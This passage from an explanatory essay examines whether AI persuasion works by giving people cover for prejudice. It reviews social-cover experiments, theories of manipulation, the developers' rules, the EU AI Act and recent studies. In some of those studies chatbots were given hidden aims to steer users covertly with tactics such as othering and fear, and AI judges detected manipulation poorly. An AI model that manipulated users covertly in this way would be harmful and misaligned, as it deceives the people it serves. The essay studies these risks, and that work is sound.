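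The 523 people who joined the campaign saw the article a second time. The researchers then asked whether they would let the campaign post a tweet from their account announcing that they had joined and linking to the article. For half of them, the tweet said that they had been shown the article *before* joining, and for the other half, *after* joining. Both versions were true, since everyone had seen it both before and after joining. But only the "before" version let followers suppose that the evidence had persuaded the person to join.

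That difference raised the share who agreed to post from 57% to 69%. A year later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 535 people and found a 9-point rise. The average rise across the two rounds was 11 points.

They ran a similar experiment with Republicans and independents. Participants watched a 30-second clip in which the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson argued that illegal immigrants commit far more violent crime than citizens do. The researchers then asked them to join a campaign to immediately deport all illegal immigrants from Mexico. Everyone watched the clip before deciding, but some received a link to it before they joined and others afterwards, so that each tweet could truthfully say which came first. The 508 who joined were 17 percentage points more likely to post the tweet if it said they had received the link before joining rather than after.

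| Campaign | Agreed to post, "after" wording | Agreed to post, "before" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against defunding the police, 2021 | 57% | 69% | +12 |
| Against defunding the police, 2022 | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| For deporting illegal Mexican immigrants | 47% | 64% | +17 |
| For protecting the Amazon rainforest | 83% | 79% | −4 |
| For abolishing daylight saving time | 75% | 79% | +4 |

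In the last two campaigns, which served as placebos, the researchers made the same change of wording for causes that carry little stigma. About a fifth of the people who supported either cause expected a serious backlash for saying so. If people avoided the "after" wording only because it was awkward, they should have avoided it here too, but in both campaigns the difference between the wordings could easily be due to chance.

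Persuasion cannot explain the 11-point difference in posting, because everyone had the same evidence and had already joined the campaign when they saw the tweet. The hope of persuading others is also an unlikely explanation, since both tweets linked to the same article. People who saw the "before" version guessed that 27% of their followers would join the campaign after reading it, and people who saw the "after" version guessed 25%, a gap too small to explain the difference in posting. The researchers also asked Democrats to choose between one of the tweets and a plain one that did not mention the article, and to explain their choice. With the "before" tweet, 25% mentioned showing followers that the article had influenced them, compared with 15% for the "after" tweet.

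A reason may give better cover if it looks authoritative. In a version where people said whether they would post the tweet without having to post it, the "before" wording added 11 points when the tweet mentioned the Princeton professor and the scientific evidence, and 5 when it described the article only as an argument. The samples were too small to show that this gap was real.

### What the audience infers

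The posters were right to expect gentler treatment with the "before" wording. Bursztyn and colleagues showed 1,040 Democrats and independents one of the anti-defunding tweets each and told them that an earlier participant had chosen to post it. When asked whether that person had probably approved a $5 donation to the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation, 35% of those shown the "before" tweet thought so, compared with 27% of those shown the "after" tweet. Respondents could also deny the person a $1 bonus, at no cost to themselves, and 40% did so with the "before" wording, compared with 47% with the "after" wording.

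A similar audience judged the deportation tweet much more harshly, and the clip helped the poster only a little. The "before" wording raised the share who thought the poster had given money to help children at the border from 8.5% to 13.4%, and cut the share who punished the poster by denying the bonus from 80% to 74%.

Bursztyn and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why the audience's knowledge matters. A person speaks up when the satisfaction of speaking exceeds the social penalty, which depends on how extreme listeners assume speakers are. In a simple version for the hostel, with invented numbers, townspeople's dislike of migrants ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone believes that closing the hostel would do the town 48 points of harm. The satisfaction of calling for closure is a person's dislike minus that harm. The social penalty is 0.8 times the gap between the average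 dislike of those who speak and the town average of 50.

At first, only people who score above 80 speak. Their average score is 90, which is 40 above the town's average, so the penalty for speaking is 32. Someone at exactly 80 gets a satisfaction of 32 (80 minus 48), which equals the penalty, so they have no preference between speaking and staying silent. Everyone in town then reads a report on the hostel's costs and decides that closure would do only 36 points of harm.

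| What listeners know | Who speaks up | Share of the town |
|---|---|---|
| There is no report yet | People above 80 | 20% |
| Speakers have read the report, but listeners don't know that they have | People above 68 | 32% |
| Speakers have read the report, and listeners know it | People above 60 | 40% |

In the second row, listeners still assume that anyone who speaks must dislike migrants intensely, so the social penalty for speaking stays at 32. In the third, they realise that the report could have prompted people with milder views to speak, and they judge speakers less harshly. This encourages people with even milder views to speak, until the speakers' average dislike falls to 80 and the penalty to 24. Persuasion accounts for the rise from 20% to 32%, and social cover accounts for the rise from 32% to 40%.

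The report can give a speaker social cover as long as listeners think it might have convinced the speaker, even if they don't find it convincing themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues show that a reason can give cover even if it puts off as many people as it wins over.

In this example, the people who speak only when they have cover score between 60 and 68. They dislike migrants more than the average townsperson does, but less than those who speak without it. An experimenter who compared only the most and least prejudiced people in town would miss the effect of cover, because the most prejudiced speak in all three cases and the least prejudiced speak in none.

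The experiments measured how prejudiced the posters looked to other people, not how prejudiced they were. A Democrat who worries about crime and bears Black Americans no ill will could still fear being thought racist, and would have good reason to prefer the "before" tweet. Someone persuaded by the article would also have good reason to prefer it, because it describes their reasons more accurately. Opposition to defunding was also common among Democrats, only 25% of whom wanted to reduce police funding in their area in 2021. The experiments provide strong evidence that a public reason helps people say things that others might attribute to prejudice, but much weaker evidence that it does so by letting them express prejudice they already have.

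### Public speech and private belief

A larger obstacle to applying these results to AI is that Bursztyn and colleagues measured what people were willing to say in public, while most AI persuasion experiments measure opinions reported privately on a survey. Everyone who saw the tweet had already joined the campaign, so the one-word change could have altered their public behaviour without changing their beliefs. Friends don't see the survey answers people give after talking with a chatbot, so social cover alone can't explain why those answers changed.

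The reasons in these experiments also had only small effects on private opinion. The *Washington Post* article shifted attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the Carlson clip was mixed. By comparison, the one-word change shifted posting by 0.25 standard deviations for the liberals and 0.35 for the conservatives.

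One reply is that public speech matters in its own right. A town council deciding whether to close a hostel hears from people who turn up and sign petitions, not from those who agree silently. Speech may also change private beliefs later, because people who hear a stigmatised view from their neighbours may come to share it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why propaganda, such as Nazi radio broadcasts, has often had larger real-world effects than information has in experiments. The reply works well for petitions, posts and meetings but less well for secret ballots, where people don't have to justify their choice to others.

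A second reply is that people also need to justify their actions to themselves. Crandall and Eshleman's model covers guilt as well as punishment, so a townsperson who is alone with a chatbot may still need a reason that spares them guilt. Bursztyn and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people used flimsy excuses to act selfishly even when their behaviour was private. Williams conjectures that people need reasons for their beliefs because they may one day have to defend them to others. If he is right, private rationalization is partly preparation for public argument.

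This second reply is the one that could explain opinion changes in AI experiments, and it fits what Kunda found about motivated reasoning. But the tweet experiments don't support it. They held private excuses constant, since everyone had the same article and had already agreed with the campaign. The experiments on selfishness don't fill the gap, because they concern money rather than prejudice. There is therefore direct evidence that reasons make people more willing to speak publicly, but only theory and analogy support the claim that AI arguments free people to follow their private prejudices.

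### Where the two views make different predictions

The information view and the permission view both predict that a message with good facts will move more people than one without. They differ on the points below. Bursztyn and colleagues tested the first two, though with tweets rather than chatbots. The other points are inferences from the two views.

| What differs | If arguments inform | If arguments give permission |
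|---|---|---|
| Whether listeners know that the speaker has seen the argument | No effect on what the speaker says | People speak more freely when listeners know |
| Whether the view carries a stigma | No effect | Public reasons help most with stigmatised views |
| How readers feel about the group | Similar effects on readers with the same prior beliefs | Largest effects on readers who dislike the group and suppress it |
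| Whether readers already knew the facts | Little effect on those who did | An effect even on those who did, once the facts are respectable to cite |
| How many good reasons the message contains | Each new one adds something | Little gain once readers have one that will serve |
| Who has to find the source credible | The reader | The people whom the reader may have to face |
| What happens when readers learn that a claim was false | Opinion moves back | Opinion stays put if another reason is available |

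Existing data on the number of reasons fit either view. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' analysis, each extra claim had less effect than the one before. This could be because later claims carried less new information, or because many listeners had already found the reason they needed. A clearer test would give some people one strong reason and others the same reason plus several more that were equally relevant and equally new to them. People who were weighing evidence should change their views more after reading the longer list.

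In a summary of their work for CEPR, a network of economists, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a reason gives no cover if only intolerant people read its source, because citing that source reveals the speaker's intolerance. By the same logic, a chatbot used by people of every political persuasion could provide good cover, since telling others that you asked it about the hostel reveals little about you. An argument it wrote for one person in private would provide less cover, unless that person could show others where it came from.

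The two views also imply different responses to a correction. Suppose the chatbot overstated the hostel's annual cost and the town publishes the true figure. Townspeople who wanted the hostel closed because of its cost should oppose it less, roughly in proportion to the error. Those who used the cost as an excuse may accept the correction and cite the safety record instead.

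## How to decide when influence is exploitative

Even if the hostel message persuaded some townspeople mainly because they dislike migrants, critics could disagree about what, if anything, was wrong with it. One might object to how it influenced people, which is the approach philosophers and AI developers mostly take. Another might object only if it led to someone getting hurt. European Union law combines these approaches by requiring both a bad method and a bad result. A third critic might ask whether the same people would have reached the same view after a fair public discussion, and a benchmark published in 2026 uses this approach.

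### Judging the method

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, good evidence might persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child they don't know is allergic to one of the ingredients. But on their account, only manipulation causes process harm, and it does so even when the outcome is good.

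They focus on process partly because outcomes depend heavily on circumstances. An AI that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also think more people agree that manipulation is harmful than agree on which outcomes are. For example, townspeople who disagree about closing the hostel might still agree on which persuasion tactics are unacceptable.

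Several of the manipulative strategies that El-Sayed and colleagues list could appear in a message about migrants. Othering divides people into "us" and "them" and attributes bad qualities to "them". Scapegoating blames a group for something that mostly has other causes. Fearmongering exaggerates dangers, for instance by treating isolated incidents as a trend. El-Sayed and colleagues place these strategies in their highest category of risk, along with deception. They place cherry-picking facts in the middle category and personalisation in the lowest. For example, telling a hurried traveller that the train is faster, and an environmentally minded one that it pollutes less, gives each a reason that bears on the choice. Personalisation becomes more dangerous when it helps a manipulative strategy work, as when a chatbot targets an anxious person with scare stories.

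The original hostel message uses none of the strategies in the highest category, and the extra 8 points of support for closure don't by themselves show that the message degraded anyone's reasoning.

The case is harder if the chatbot chooses its facts to suit the listener. Suppose it is arguing for the hostel to be closed and has three true facts: the annual cost, a failed fire inspection and an assault by a resident three years ago. It tells most people about the cost first. One man complains about migrants early in the conversation, so it tells him about the assault.

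Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups most theories of manipulation under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. The verdict on the assault depends on which idea is applied.

An influential bypassing theory, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The man may know that the chatbot's aim is to get the hostel closed. He doesn't know that it mentioned the assault because of what he said about migrants, so on this theory the chatbot manipulated him. If it had told him why it chose that fact, the theory would not count this as manipulation. Noggle objects that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious. An open tirade against migrants raises the same problem for the theory, because its influence isn't hidden.

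A broader version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. That would cover the tirade, but also graphic pictures of the damage smoking does, which may seem a fair way to discourage smoking even if they tell smokers nothing new.

According to trickery theories, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state. In Noggle's 1996 version, a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it focuses too much on something less relevant. The chatbot could therefore trick the man without telling him anything false. If he worries more about one old assault than about a fire risk to everyone in the building, he is focusing too much on the less relevant danger. But if the assault was the latest of many, and any fair account of the hostel would start with them, then he has learned something important. Under most trickery theories, telling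 him about it would not be manipulation, even if the chatbot did so for a bad reason.

Some trickery theorists would disagree, because they judge the reason by the manipulator's own standards. On their view, the chatbot's operator is manipulating people if he thinks that disliking migrants is a poor reason to close a hostel but uses that dislike to persuade them anyway. This test is hard to apply to a language model, which may have no standards of its own. Michael Klenk's theory, which Noggle also describes, partly avoids this problem by defining manipulators as people who influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. A developer who trained a chatbot only to move opinion as far as possible could fit that description without having any view about migrants.

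Pressure theories concern the penalties that a manipulator imposes on people who don't comply. Mentioning the assault imposes no penalty. If the chatbot added that the man's neighbours would shun him for supporting the hostel, it would be applying pressure.

The chatbot's need to start with some fact doesn't justify starting with whatever will best stir up a listener's dislike, though its operator might offer that defence. People defend "nudges", which are small choices of design or wording that steer people without forcing them, in a similar way. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Noggle answers with a story about a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

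So an accurate fact, chosen because the listener dislikes a group, fails the hidden-influence standard unless the chatbot discloses why it chose that fact. It passes the pressure standard, and whether it passes the trickery standard depends on whether it leaves the listener with a distorted view. The trickery standard is the most useful of the three for testing, because a tester can ask whether the man's view of the hostel is now more distorted than it would be if he had been given a fair selection of facts. That is close to asking whether his opinion moved further than the evidence warrants.

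### The developers' own rules

AI companies also set process standards for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also says that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

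The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in 2025 put more weight on whose purposes the influence serves. They forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count psychological manipulation, selective emphasis, and leaving out viewpoints as forms of steering. A separate rule allows general political persuasion but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group to manipulate their political views.

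Under Anthropic's rule, a chatbot could try to make the man afraid of a fire, because the fear would fit the facts. Using one old assault to make him afraid of migrants would be much harder to defend. The disclosure test shows the problem, since few operators would want their chatbot to say, "I brought up the assault because you seem to dislike migrants." OpenAI's rule about agendas fits less well, because a chatbot that argues for closure on an operator's instructions is not pursuing its own agenda. Its rule about targeted political content fits better. That rule would let the chatbot write a leaflet for the whole town but not one designed to exploit a particular group's resentments.

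The two documents also differ in whom they protect most directly. Anthropic's rules on manipulation cover the people Claude is talking to. If a user asks Claude to write a leaflet aimed at others, Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm apply instead. OpenAI's rule on political targeting covers material that a user might send to someone else. Both documents set out what the companies want from their models, so neither is evidence of how the models behave.

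### Judging the harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to them or someone else.

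All of these conditions must hold. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) adds that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. It also calls for a narrow reading of the bans, because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

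The hostel message could meet some of the conditions even with true figures. The EU's Court of Justice has held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The operator doesn't need to have intended harm, and the European Commission counts forming opinions and beliefs as part of the decision-making that the law protects.

When a system targets a group, the authorities are to consider how a technique would affect the "average" individual within that group. If the chatbot targeted townspeople who dislike migrants, the authorities could ask how the message would affect a typical member of that group, rather than an average resident of the town, who might barely react.

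The harm threshold is the hardest condition to meet. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the authorities may weigh how severe it is, how many people it affects, and whether it lasts. If the message is likely to lead the council to close the hostel and leave forty workers homeless, the harm to them could qualify. If a few hundred readers give higher ratings on a survey and then do nothing, the threshold almost certainly would not be met. The message and its effect on people's reasoning could be the same in both cases. A standard based on outcomes makes sense for a law with heavy penalties, but it would exclude most of the influence that persuasion experiments can measure.

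Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission says the ban does not cover exploiting people who are vulnerable for any other reason. An official explanation of the law, on the Commission's *Recital 29* page, mentions ethnic and religious minorities as people whose situation may leave them open to exploitation. The ban could therefore protect a migrant worker from a chatbot that exploited the worker's precarious position, but it does not treat a neighbour's dislike of migrants as a vulnerability.

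Prejudice could still matter under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit "cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors", and this description is not limited to the groups listed in the other ban. A chatbot that exploited a listener's hatred of migrants, Republicans or Democrats might fit it. To be banned, the chatbot would also have to impair the person's decision and threaten significant harm.

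It is uncertain how the authorities would treat such a case. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and each case depends on its facts. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, no authority had announced enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

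### Comparing AI with public deliberation

Process standards require agreement about what counts as good reasoning, and outcome standards require agreement about harm. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to avoid both problems by comparing AI with a procedure that people already have grounds to trust.

The procedure is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about policies, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they survey the same citizens again. The change in the average answer is meant to show how public opinion would shift if people had the time and information to think an issue through.

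Hewitt and colleagues used results from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals on voting reform, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and the behaviour of AI chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and had each of them talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, for about ten minutes. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade.

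For each proposal, the researchers compared the shift in average opinion after the chatbot conversations with the shift in the deliberative poll. If AI influences people much as deliberation does, proposals that gained support in the polls should also tend to gain support after the conversations.

The association was statistically significant both for the questions on American politics and policy and for those on chatbots. It did not appear in the control group, so merely using a chatbot cannot explain it. It also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others.

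The chatbots differed from deliberation, though, in their effect on the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The deliberative polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the chatbots left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a chatbot could confirm each party's low opinion of the other while the overall averages moved in the same direction as in a deliberative poll.

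Averages can hide such differences, as they did for the two towns earlier. Suppose that half the town dislikes migrants, and that a deliberative poll and two chatbots all address the proposal to close the hostel. The numbers below are invented:

| Source of influence | Change among people who dislike migrants | Change among everyone else | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | +4 | +4 | +4 |
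| Chatbot that presents the evidence fairly | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Chatbot that plays on dislike of migrants | +8 | 0 | +4 |

On this proposal, both chatbots match the poll perfectly. Breaking the results down by how people feel about migrants would expose the difference, but a breakdown by party might not.

A prejudice shared by the deliberating group would be a worse problem. If nearly everyone in the group disliked migrants and their discussion kept returning to the assault, support for closure might rise by 10 points. A chatbot that exploited the same dislike and moved opinion by 10 points would then look as trustworthy as the poll, while one that put the assault in proportion and moved opinion by 2 points would look like the outlier.

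Deliberative polls have some protection against this because the briefing materials present both sides, the experts disagree with one another, and participants meet people with different views. These safeguards work best when only some of the group holds the prejudice, and less well when almost everyone does, especially if the people they dislike are not in the room. A random sample of 100 people from a town of 20,000 would probably include none of the hostel's forty residents.

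Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure is free of bias, since someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. They recommend investigating any question on which a model and a poll differ sharply, because the model may sometimes be the better influence. But when the model and the people polled share a prejudice, their results agree, so comparing them won't reveal it.

So far, the benchmark also leaves out immigration, the subject on which ethnic prejudice seems most likely to matter. The researchers excluded it, along with some other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the most recent poll. Their results are encouraging about how chatbots influence opinion on tax and energy policy, but they provide little evidence about the hostel case.

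### Separating the method from the motive

Each of these standards has trouble with manipulation for a good cause. Suppose a chatbot uses the assault to frighten people into closing the hostel. In one case its operator wants the land for a car park, and in another the operator knows the building could burn down at any moment. The chatbot affects people's reasoning in the same way in both cases, but most people would judge the second operator less harshly.

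*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) splits the assessment into two stages. Its taxonomy, PUPPET, first identifies manipulation by three signs: a concealed aim, the exploitation of cognitive or emotional weaknesses, and tailoring to the individual. An influence need not show all three to count as manipulation. The second stage is moral evaluation, which depends on whether the influence serves the user or some competing interest, how vulnerable the user is, how easily they could reverse the resulting action, and how much power each side has. In the hostel case, both operators' chatbots would count as manipulative at the first stage, and would differ only at the second.

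The researchers built the same separation into an experiment with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments, and others had a hidden aim that was good for the user. Both kinds received the same instructions to steer the person covertly and the same set of manipulative tactics. A third, neutral kind had no hidden aim. Some chatbots of each kind tailored what they said to the participant's personality, values and circumstances.

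Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. Their ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, but the changes went in both directions and the median was close to zero, so the chatbots moved people towards their aims by less than 15.7 points on average. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief.

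Shen and colleagues then examined whether existing tools for spotting manipulation could identify which conversations had changed people's minds. They had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects. Eight of the nine resulting measures had almost no correlation with how far beliefs had moved. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

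Because these correlations are low, a tester who found manipulative language in a message about the hostel would have learned very little about whether it had persuaded anyone. The detectors may still be good at recognising such language.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about prejudice. The tactics included moral outrage and appeals to loyalty towards one's own group, but none disparaged another group, and the researchers did not measure which groups the participants disliked. The experiment does give some idea of how reliably people can apply a process standard. When two trained annotators labelled the tactic in each of 98 chatbot messages, they chose the same label 55% of the time. They agreed more often when they rated how strongly the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim, doing so in 13 of 17 conversations.

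## Can appeals to prejudice be recognised in the text?

The easiest way to find out whether a message exploits prejudice would be to read it. A developer could check a chatbot's output before release without recruiting people to test it on, and could have another language model do the reading. This would work only if the reader could reliably spot an appeal to prejudice, and if messages containing one changed minds in a way that other messages did not. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues examined both conditions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

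### Counting manipulative cues

The Google DeepMind team wanted to separate two things that a test of manipulation might measure. Propensity, their proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative cues. These cues are features of a text, such as an appeal to fear, that raters count as signs of manipulation. Efficacy, their proxy for outcome harm, is how far the model's messages change what people believe or do.

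The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investments and one on health supplements. Participants gave an opinion or preference from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and answered again. They could then act on their answer. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to an invented campaign group.

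The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of learning about the topic. Some talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. Others talked with a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that argued for one side, without any AI. Comparing the conversations with the cards shows what a conversation added to one-sided written arguments.

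The researchers tracked eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. Othering and maligning, which combines othering and scapegoating from El-Sayed and colleagues' list, is the closest to an appeal to prejudice. Scapegoating is blame without enough justification, "often based on prejudice, bias, or incomplete information".

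A language model judge then read every response Gemini gave in the policy experiments. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

More than three times as many responses contained cues, but the results were almost the same. These are the shares of participants in the policy experiments who did what the model or the cards were pushing them to do:

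| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Not told to manipulate | Cards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

A person counted as having strengthened a belief only if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. On all four measures, the differences between the two AI conditions could easily be due to chance.

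Instructions to manipulate made a detectable difference in three of the twelve comparisons across policy, investments and health. They strengthened more people's investment preferences (49% against 42%) and did better on both measures of belief in the health experiments. The judge did not count cues in the health experiments, so it is unknown whether extra cues explain the gains there. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

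The cues may still have had an effect. Even with instructions to manipulate, about 70% of responses contained no cues, which limits how much they could change the average. Some cues may also have helped while others backfired.

How often a model uses cues also depends on whom it is talking to. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a language model playing their part, the share of responses containing a cue rose to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without. A developer who tested only on simulated users would have estimated more than twice the rate found with real people.

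### Othering and changes of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether people were more likely to change their minds in conversations that contained a particular cue. Participants changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more in conversations that contained othering and maligning, or that cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. At first sight, this suggests that disparaging a group persuades people and that frightening them does not.

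The associations could be statistically significant and still very small. The data include about 1,300 policy conversations for testing whether people strengthened a belief, and about 1,000 for testing whether they changed sides. With samples of that size, a correlation of 0.06 passes the usual test for significance, but a cue with that correlation would account for less than 0.5% of the variation in outcomes.

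Some of the correlations could also be flukes. The researchers were exploring, so they did not adjust their significance threshold for the number of correlations they tested. If they had tested all eight cues against all four outcomes, they could expect one or two significant results by chance alone. They left out cues with too few observations, so they may have run fewer tests than that.

A larger problem is that the instructions to manipulate were assigned at random, but the cues the model used with each person were not. They depended on what the person said. Suppose a chatbot argues for closing the hostel with 100 townspeople who dislike migrants and 100 who do not. Whatever it says, 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second come to support closure. The chatbot disparages migrants in 60 of its conversations with the first group, because those people tend to raise the subject, and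 in 10 of its conversations with the second.

Even if the model's disparaging remarks had no effect, about 32 of the 70 people who heard them (46%) would still be persuaded, compared with 38 of the 130 who didn't hear them (29%). This would produce a correlation of 0.16 between disparagement and persuasion. The same reasoning could explain why fear was associated with less persuasion. If the model turned to frightening claims when someone resisted, fear would appear mostly in conversations that were already failing.

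The policies in the experiments were also poorly suited to testing ethnic or religious prejudice. The Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the employment status of gig workers. The Americans discussed funding for public broadcasters, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and police use of facial recognition. The British discussed taxes on private schools, high-speed rail and police use of facial recognition. A model could malign migrants while discussing some of these subjects, but it could more easily malign wealthy parents, delivery companies or politicians. Public broadcasting divides Republicans and Democrats, however, so a model could appeal to partisan hostility when discussing it.

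The researchers did not measure how participants felt about any of these groups. The positive correlation for othering could therefore come from participants accepting harsh but fair criticism of a company, from dislike they already held, or from neither. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) wrote that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, but that understanding why would take further research.

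### How well an AI judge recognises a cue

All these results depend on the language model that labelled the conversations. Akbulut and colleagues first tested it on clear examples that between two and five professors had labelled. Its labels matched theirs in 94.8% of cases. Of the responses it labelled as containing a cue, 92.8% did contain one (precision), and it found 93.8% of the responses that contained a cue (recall). These figures cover all eight cues together, so its accuracy on othering could be higher or lower.

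The judge did much worse on harder examples. For each cue, the researchers collected up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled these responses, as did the updated judge. The updated judge's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, and its precision was 69.9%.

Experts then labelled a small number of the hard examples. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the AI judge, and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary people. The researchers take this to mean that the judge applied a more stable, if conservative, definition of a cue. That may be right, but 0.15 is very low. The researchers had prompted the judge with examples of manipulation, yet it often disagreed with the experts about whether a borderline response was manipulative.

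The hard examples include no appeals that the earlier judge missed, because it had flagged all of them. The easier examples were clear by design, so neither test can show how many subtle appeals the judge missed. If it missed many, some conversations that it counted as free of othering would have contained it, making any real link between othering and belief change look weaker.

### The label "appeal to fear/prejudice"

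Researchers tried to label appeals to prejudice in news articles before chatbots became widespread. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which professional annotators read 451 articles and marked every passage that used one of 18 propaganda techniques. One technique was the "appeal to fear/prejudice", building support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative, "possibly based on preconceived judgments". The paper's example is "stop those refugees; they are terrorists". Of the 7,485 uses of propaganda techniques the annotators marked, 367 were appeals to fear or prejudice.

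The label covers some messages that have little to do with prejudice. One passage with this label warns that Christians will suffer "persecution of the faithful by their own shepherds", which is frightening but does not depend on dislike of an outside group. The label also leaves out much of the hostility towards groups in the articles, because the annotators had other labels for it. Name-calling had its own label, with examples such as "Republican congressweasels" and "lefties", and scapegoating came under the label for oversimplifying the cause of a problem.

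The technique closest to exploiting prejudice may be what the researchers call *reductio ad Hitlerum*, which means discrediting an idea by saying it is popular with people the audience hates, as in "Only one kind of person can think this way: a communist." The annotators marked it 66 times, and anyone who counted only appeals to fear and prejudice would miss all of these passages.

The annotators often disagreed. Working separately, one pair reached an agreement of 0.24 and the other 0.28, where 1 would mean they had marked the same passages with the same labels. They disagreed mainly because one person had overlooked a passage, rather than because they had labelled it differently. Each pair then discussed its choices with a third person, and agreement with the final annotations ranged from 0.39 to 0.74.

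Da San Martino and colleagues used professionals because the ordinary annotators they tried first had trouble setting aside their own opinions and were unlikely to recognise even blatant propaganda if they agreed with it. A rater who dislikes migrants might similarly read a slur against the hostel's residents as a plain description, and one who dislikes Republicans might do the same with "congressweasels".

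Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, used this collection of articles to test whether language models could find the techniques. They tried three models with several kinds of prompt and compared the results with those of smaller models that other researchers had trained on the annotated articles. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. A model scores well only if it finds most of the marked passages without flagging many others.

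| Detector | Best F1 for appeals to fear |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.07 |
| Multi-Granularity Network (trained on the articles) | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-CRF (trained on the articles) | 0.48 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.16 only when the prompt had it write down relevant background knowledge before answering. Even then, it found 15% of the marked passages, and 84% of the passages it flagged were not marked. The RoBERTa model did better, but of the six techniques in the study, it scored lowest on appeals to fear.

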